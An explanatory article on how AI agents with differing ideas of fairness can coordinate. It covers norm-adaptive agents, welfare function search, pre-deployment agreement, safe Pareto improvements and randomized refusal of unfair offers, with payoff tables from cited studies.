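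Stastny and colleagues gave each tit-for-tat agent one of two welfare functions. The first was the sum, and the second was the sum minus a penalty for differences between the agents' recent rewards. The second selects SS in the running example if the penalty is large enough. An early draft, *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems* (Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues, 2021), reports the average payoffs per round over 40 training runs.

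| Agents in the running example | Trained together | Trained apart |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat, both maximise the sum | 3.97, 1.01 | 3.87, 0.97 |
| Tit-for-tat, both penalise inequality | 2.00, 2.00 | 2.00, 2.00 |
| Tit-for-tat, one of each | – | 0.00, 0.00 |
| LOLA | 2.69, 1.34 | 1.30, 0.70 |

When agents were paired with partners they hadn't trained with, they lost little or nothing if both had the same welfare function and everything if their functions differed. LOLA agents lost about half. Their training runs ended near (4, 1), (3, 1.5) or (2, 2), so agents from separate runs often had incompatible strategies. These pairs averaged almost exactly the payoffs of the randomising equilibrium, 1.33 and 0.67.

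In the final paper, agents usually kept cooperating with strangers in the prisoner's dilemma and the ordinary Coin Game. In the two bargaining problems, they did slightly worse with strangers who shared their welfare function and much worse with those who didn't. To compare the games, the researchers scored each pair by whichever welfare function rated its result highest, with 0 for a failure to cooperate and 1 for the best possible result. A pair could therefore score 1 at either BB or SS.

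In the running example, training for the sum sometimes produced agents that settled on SS, so a principal who trains an agent to maximise the sum can't assume that it has learned to do so. The researchers discarded the runs that settled on SS, which made the division between criteria cleaner. In the bargaining version of the Coin Game, nearly all LOLA agents learned fairly equal outcomes. The researchers labelled agents "utilitarian" if their outcomes were slightly closer to the largest sum, and these labels made little difference to how well agents cooperated.

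### Checking for another criterion before punishing

The tit-for-tat agents failed in different ways in the two bargaining problems. In the running example, nobody gains by choosing a different concert from their partner, so the agents didn't treat a mismatch as defection. They had no other way to respond to it, so they kept choosing different concerts. In the Coin Game, agents sometimes mistook a partner with a different idea of fairness for a cheat and punished it.

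Stastny and colleagues' remedy is a norm-adaptive agent, which has a list of acceptable welfare functions instead of just one.

1. The agent picks a function from its list and follows it.
2. If its partner seems to be following a different welfare function, the agent picks again from its own list.
3. If its partner is defecting instead, the agent punishes it.

Suppose both agents in the running example accept the sum and the minimum, and pick at random. They have an even chance of matching each time, so on average they fail once before they succeed. They then stay at BB or SS with equal probability, and their expected payoffs approach (3, 1.5) in a long game.

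The table gives the scores for agents from separate training runs in the bargaining version of the Coin Game.

| First agent accepts | Second accepts only the sum | Second accepts only the equality function | Second accepts both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the sum | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Only the equality function | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Both | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The worst pairing scores 0.12. Making the second agent flexible raises this to 0.69, and making the first flexible raises it to 0.91. Only one agent has to adapt, provided its list includes a function that its partner accepts. If the lists have nothing in common, the agents still fail.

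The table also shows that whether a disagreement does harm can depend on which agent holds which view. When the first agent accepts only the equality function and the second only the sum, they still score 0.92. A likely explanation is that the shared coins favour the first agent. If that agent wants equality, it would let its partner take extra coins, but a partner that maximises the sum never takes them, so the first agent has nothing to punish. If the first agent instead maximises the sum, it treats taking those extra coins as theft.

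Norm-adaptive agents have to know their partner's rewards to work out what it is trying to do, and Stastny and colleagues assume that they have this knowledge. A principal could exploit this by misreporting its agent's rewards. In the running example, if player 1's principal reports payoffs a quarter of their true size, the egalitarian criterion selects BB, so an agent that accepts this criterion will accept the outcome player 1 prefers.

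### The price of flexibility

When a flexible agent meets a stubborn one, they end up using the welfare function the stubborn agent accepts. The early draft illustrates this with a protocol in which agents announce the welfare functions they accept and choose one at random from those they both accept. The payoffs below are for a stubborn player 1 that accepts only the sum, a stubborn player 2 that accepts only the equality function, and flexible players that accept both.

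| | Player 2 is stubborn | Player 2 is flexible |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 is stubborn | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| Player 1 is flexible | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

Two flexible agents do well, but either principal could gain by making its own agent stubborn. The principals therefore face another bargaining problem over who gives way. Flexibility is the better choice for either principal if the other's agent is stubborn with probability above one third. If each principal makes its agent stubborn a third of the time, neither can gain by changing, and their expected payoffs are 2.67 and 1.33. That is twice what they get if they randomise over the concerts themselves, so the protocol helps even when both principals act selfishly. In a pure coordination game, an agent loses nothing by accepting every option.

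Agents that can't be exploited also can't do very well against a partner that disagrees. Suppose each agent plays its part in the equilibrium its own criterion selects. Player 1 can't earn more against player 2's policy than it would at player 2's preferred equilibrium, because no player can gain by deviating alone from an equilibrium. The same holds for player 2. In the running example, this limits a utilitarian player 1 to 2 and an egalitarian player 2 to 1. They would reach (2, 1) if they attended each concert together a third of the time and missed each other the remaining third.

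Stastny and colleagues state this limit more strictly, claiming that neither player can ever get more than it would at whichever of the two equilibria is worse for it. That isn't true if each agent follows the criterion that favours its partner. Suppose player 1 starts with S and player 2 with B, and both are built to take turns after an initial clash. They then average (3, 1.5) in a long game. Neither policy gives a partner any reason to deviate, because a partner who provoked the clash would get its favourite concert only every second round instead of every round.

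### Finding a workable criterion by trial

An agent that doesn't know its partner's views can try several welfare functions and keep the one that gives it the highest payoff. In *The Danger Of Arrogance*, Levi, Lu and colleagues (2024) developed one such method, Welfare Function Search. They observe that LOLA and similar methods tend to choose as if the partner will always respond in its own best interest. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other. An agent that reasons this way drives straight because it expects the other to swerve, so two such agents crash. In the running example, the same reasoning leads player 1 to choose B and player 2 to choose S.

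Levi and colleagues keep the assumption that the partner responds selfishly but let the agent maximise something other than its own payoff. They call the result a welfare equilibrium. Their search method gives an agent a short list of objectives, such as its own payoff, the lower of the two payoffs, and the smallest possible difference between them. The agent learns with one objective for an episode, records its own final reward, and starts again. Over time it favours the objectives that have led to the highest rewards.

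When agents that used the search played Chicken against each other, they learned to reject their own payoff as an objective and avoided the crash. Against a simple learner that adjusts to its partner, they learned to maximise their own payoff and got the best result for themselves. Agents using this method therefore treat flexible partners just as a stubborn agent would.

The objectives available to the agents can affect which player benefits. In the running example, suppose each agent can maximize either its own payoff or the minimum of the two players' payoffs. Player 2 chooses S under either objective, so player 1 learns to choose S too, and they end at SS. If the sum of the payoffs replaces the minimum, player 1 chooses B under either objective, and player 2 has to adapt.

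Because an agent judges each objective by its own reward, a partner can't persuade it to adopt one that earns it less. But the agent still needs the partner's payoffs to calculate the minimum of their payoffs or the difference between them, and both depend on the units used to report those payoffs. The agents must also be able to start over many times to find out which principle of fairness works best, which is possible in a simulator but not for two companies signing a contract.

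### Agreeing before deployment

Principals can avoid normative disagreement by agreeing on a welfare function in advance. *Towards Cooperative Learning Equilibrium in Reinforcement Learning* (Clifton and Riché, 2020) shows that this can work even if nobody yet knows the environment the agents will act in. Each principal submits a learning algorithm, and the algorithms learn to maximise the agreed function as the agents act. If one agent deviates, the other punishes it for a limited period and then resumes cooperation.

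Clifton and Riché prove that, under certain conditions, neither principal can gain by submitting a different algorithm. The proof requires that each agent can check whether the other is following the agreed algorithm. When agents can't check this directly, they use a statistical test to compare how well cooperation and defection explain the other's actions. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents that used this test cooperated with each other and punished a learner that optimized only for its own reward.

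Principals who agree on a welfare function may still find several outcomes tied for the highest score, so they also need a way to break ties. They may also disagree about the function itself. If both know that their agents will play the running example, player 1's principal has a reason to propose the sum, and player 2's principal has a reason to propose the minimum. Agreement should be easier before either principal knows which side its agent will be on.

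Developers are already building particular criteria into agents. *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* (2026), for example, uses the Nash solution as the standard for a system that proposes how to divide resources. Two principals can prevent a clash by adopting such a system together, but choosing different systems can cause one.

Even if principals agree on a criterion in advance, they can still gain by misreporting their payoffs. When the criterion maximizes the sum of payoffs or the smallest payoff, they can do this by changing the units they report in. Under the Nash criterion, they can do it by hiding their aversion to risk.

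### Making failure less costly

Agents that disagree about what is fair can still agree to make their disagreement less harmful. One way is a safe Pareto improvement, a change that leaves every party at least as well off, however they would otherwise have bargained. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer describe two countries that both want to annex a desert with oil under it. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, suggest how two parties could avoid a war over such territory. Their representatives could hold a lottery that awards the territory with the same probabilities as a war would. Each side would keep its chance of winning and avoid the harm of fighting.

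DiGiovanni and colleagues construct such improvements for programs that can read each other's source code. Each program has a default way of playing and a plan for renegotiating.

1. Each program checks whether the other is also willing to renegotiate.
2. If it is, both work out what their default strategies would do.
3. If the result would be wasteful and both plans name the same improvement on it, they carry out that improvement.
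4. Otherwise, they play their defaults.

In one example, two AI assistants, players 1 and 2, are scheduling a meeting. The first slot is worth 3 to player 1 and 1 to player 2, the second is worth 1 to player 1 and 3 to player 2, and the third is worth 1 to each. If both insist on their favourite, they don't meet and get nothing. Programs that renegotiate can move to the third slot instead.

DiGiovanni and colleagues also show that, under certain assumptions about what players believe, each selfish player does at least as well by accepting any renegotiation up to the point where it gets its lowest payoff from any Pareto-optimal outcome. That point is the third slot in the scheduling game and (2, 1) in the running example, where player 1's lowest such payoff is 2, at SS, and player 2's is 1, at BB. This is also the most that two unexploitable agents can get if each insists on its own favourite.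 Neither side loses bargaining power by accepting this fallback, because its partner gets no more than it would have by giving in.

The fallback can still make agents more stubborn. If (2, 1) replaces the (0, 0) in the table of stubborn and flexible agents, player 1 gets 2 against a stubborn partner whether it insists or gives in. Against a flexible partner, it gets more by insisting. The same is true of player 2, so neither loses anything by insisting. If both insist, they get 2 and 1, which is less than the 2.67 and 1.33 they could expect when a clash left them with nothing. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) treats this as an open problem. A party may refuse the arrangement unless it is confident that the other won't demand more as a result.

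These guarantees also require both sides to know the payoffs. Suppose a desert is worth 100 to each of two countries, and each would lose 20 by fighting, whoever wins. If both think they have a 60% chance of winning, each expects 40 from war and would prefer a fair lottery, which is worth 50. If both think they have an 80% chance, each expects 60 and no lottery can satisfy both. Private information can produce this overconfidence, and each side also has a reason to exaggerate its strength.

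Recent work tries to relax some of the other assumptions. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) study improvements that rely on promises whose breach anyone can detect by watching the game, such as a promise never to use a certain action, so no one needs to read source code. In *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) consider a principal who can choose which game the agents play, and show how to infer that one game is better than another without predicting which equilibrium the agents will reach.

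DiGiovanni's agenda also proposes testing whether current language models make commitments that would rule out such improvements later. For instance, a system with strict instructions never to change its goals might be unable to adopt a harmless substitute goal for an opponent to threaten. One reader objected that powerful AI systems would work all this out themselves. DiGiovanni agrees that they probably would, but argues that people or earlier systems might rule out these improvements first. According to the agenda, current models mostly reason poorly about these ideas, even when given plenty of background material.

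### Refusing unfair offers at random

An agent can also protect its own idea of fairness without rejecting everyone who disagrees. Suppose two players are splitting $10 in an ultimatum game, where both get nothing if the responder refuses. The responder thinks $5 each is fair, but the proposer demands $6. Always accepting such demands would encourage proposers to make them, while always refusing would leave both players with nothing even when their views of fairness differ only slightly. Yudkowsky (2016) suggests in *Ultimatum Game* that the responder accept with a probability just under 5/6. The proposer then expects slightly less than $5, so it gains nothing by demanding more than the responder thinks is fair.

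Yudkowsky's formula for the probability of accepting an offer of q dollars below $5 is

(5 / (10 − q))^1.01.

An offer of $4 has about an 83% chance of acceptance, so the proposer expects $4.98 and the responder $3.32. The exponent makes larger demands slightly less profitable than smaller ones. If the proposer honestly believes $6 is its fair share, the two still keep most of the value on average.

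In the running example, suppose player 2 thinks the fair coin is right and player 1 insists on BB. To deter this, player 2 can agree to BB with a probability just under 3/4, so that player 1 expects slightly less than the 3 it would have got from the coin. Player 2 then expects only about 0.75, half what it would have got from the coin, so deterring greed can reduce the responder's payoff more than the proposer's.

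People behave somewhat like this. In figures that Yudkowsky cites, responders accepted 96% of $5 offers, 79% of $4 offers and 45% of $3 offers. A proposer would therefore earn $4.80, $4.74 and $3.15 on average, respectively, and would do best to offer an even split. Among responders who scored high on a test of reflective thinking, 92% accepted $4 offers, which would make offering $4 more profitable than offering $5.

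The idea grew out of an earlier post by Yudkowsky, *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*. Yudkowsky's rule there is to accept an unfair bargain only if the other side also does worse than it would under a fair one. Suppose one agent considers (12, 12) fair and its partner considers (11, 13) fair. They can settle on (10, 11), because each side then gets less than either view of fairness would give it. In the comments, Stuart Armstrong proposed giving each agent what the other considers its fair share, which is (11, 12) here. This wastes less, but the partner's payoff no longer depends on its own demand, so it loses nothing by demanding more at the other's expense. For that reason, other commenters preferred to keep at least a small penalty. In the running example, Armstrong's rule gives a utilitarian player 1 and an egalitarian player 2 (2,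 1).

Random refusal deters only partners who know about it before they commit to a demand. DiGiovanni objects to a similar policy on the grounds that a partner may commit to a greedy demand because it expects the agent to behave differently. Once both have committed, the agent can only carry out its refusals and accept the losses.

The method is also vulnerable to lies about payoffs. Yudkowsky gives the example of a car that is worth $5,000 to its only seller and $8,000 to its only buyer. If both think an equal split of the gain is fair, the price should be $6,500. But a buyer who claims to value the car at $7,000 can offer $6,000. The seller believes this splits the gain equally and accepts with certainty, although the buyer gains $2,000 and the seller $1,000. Armstrong had earlier proved that no bargaining solution can always reach a Pareto-optimal outcome and also remove every incentive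 to lie about payoffs.
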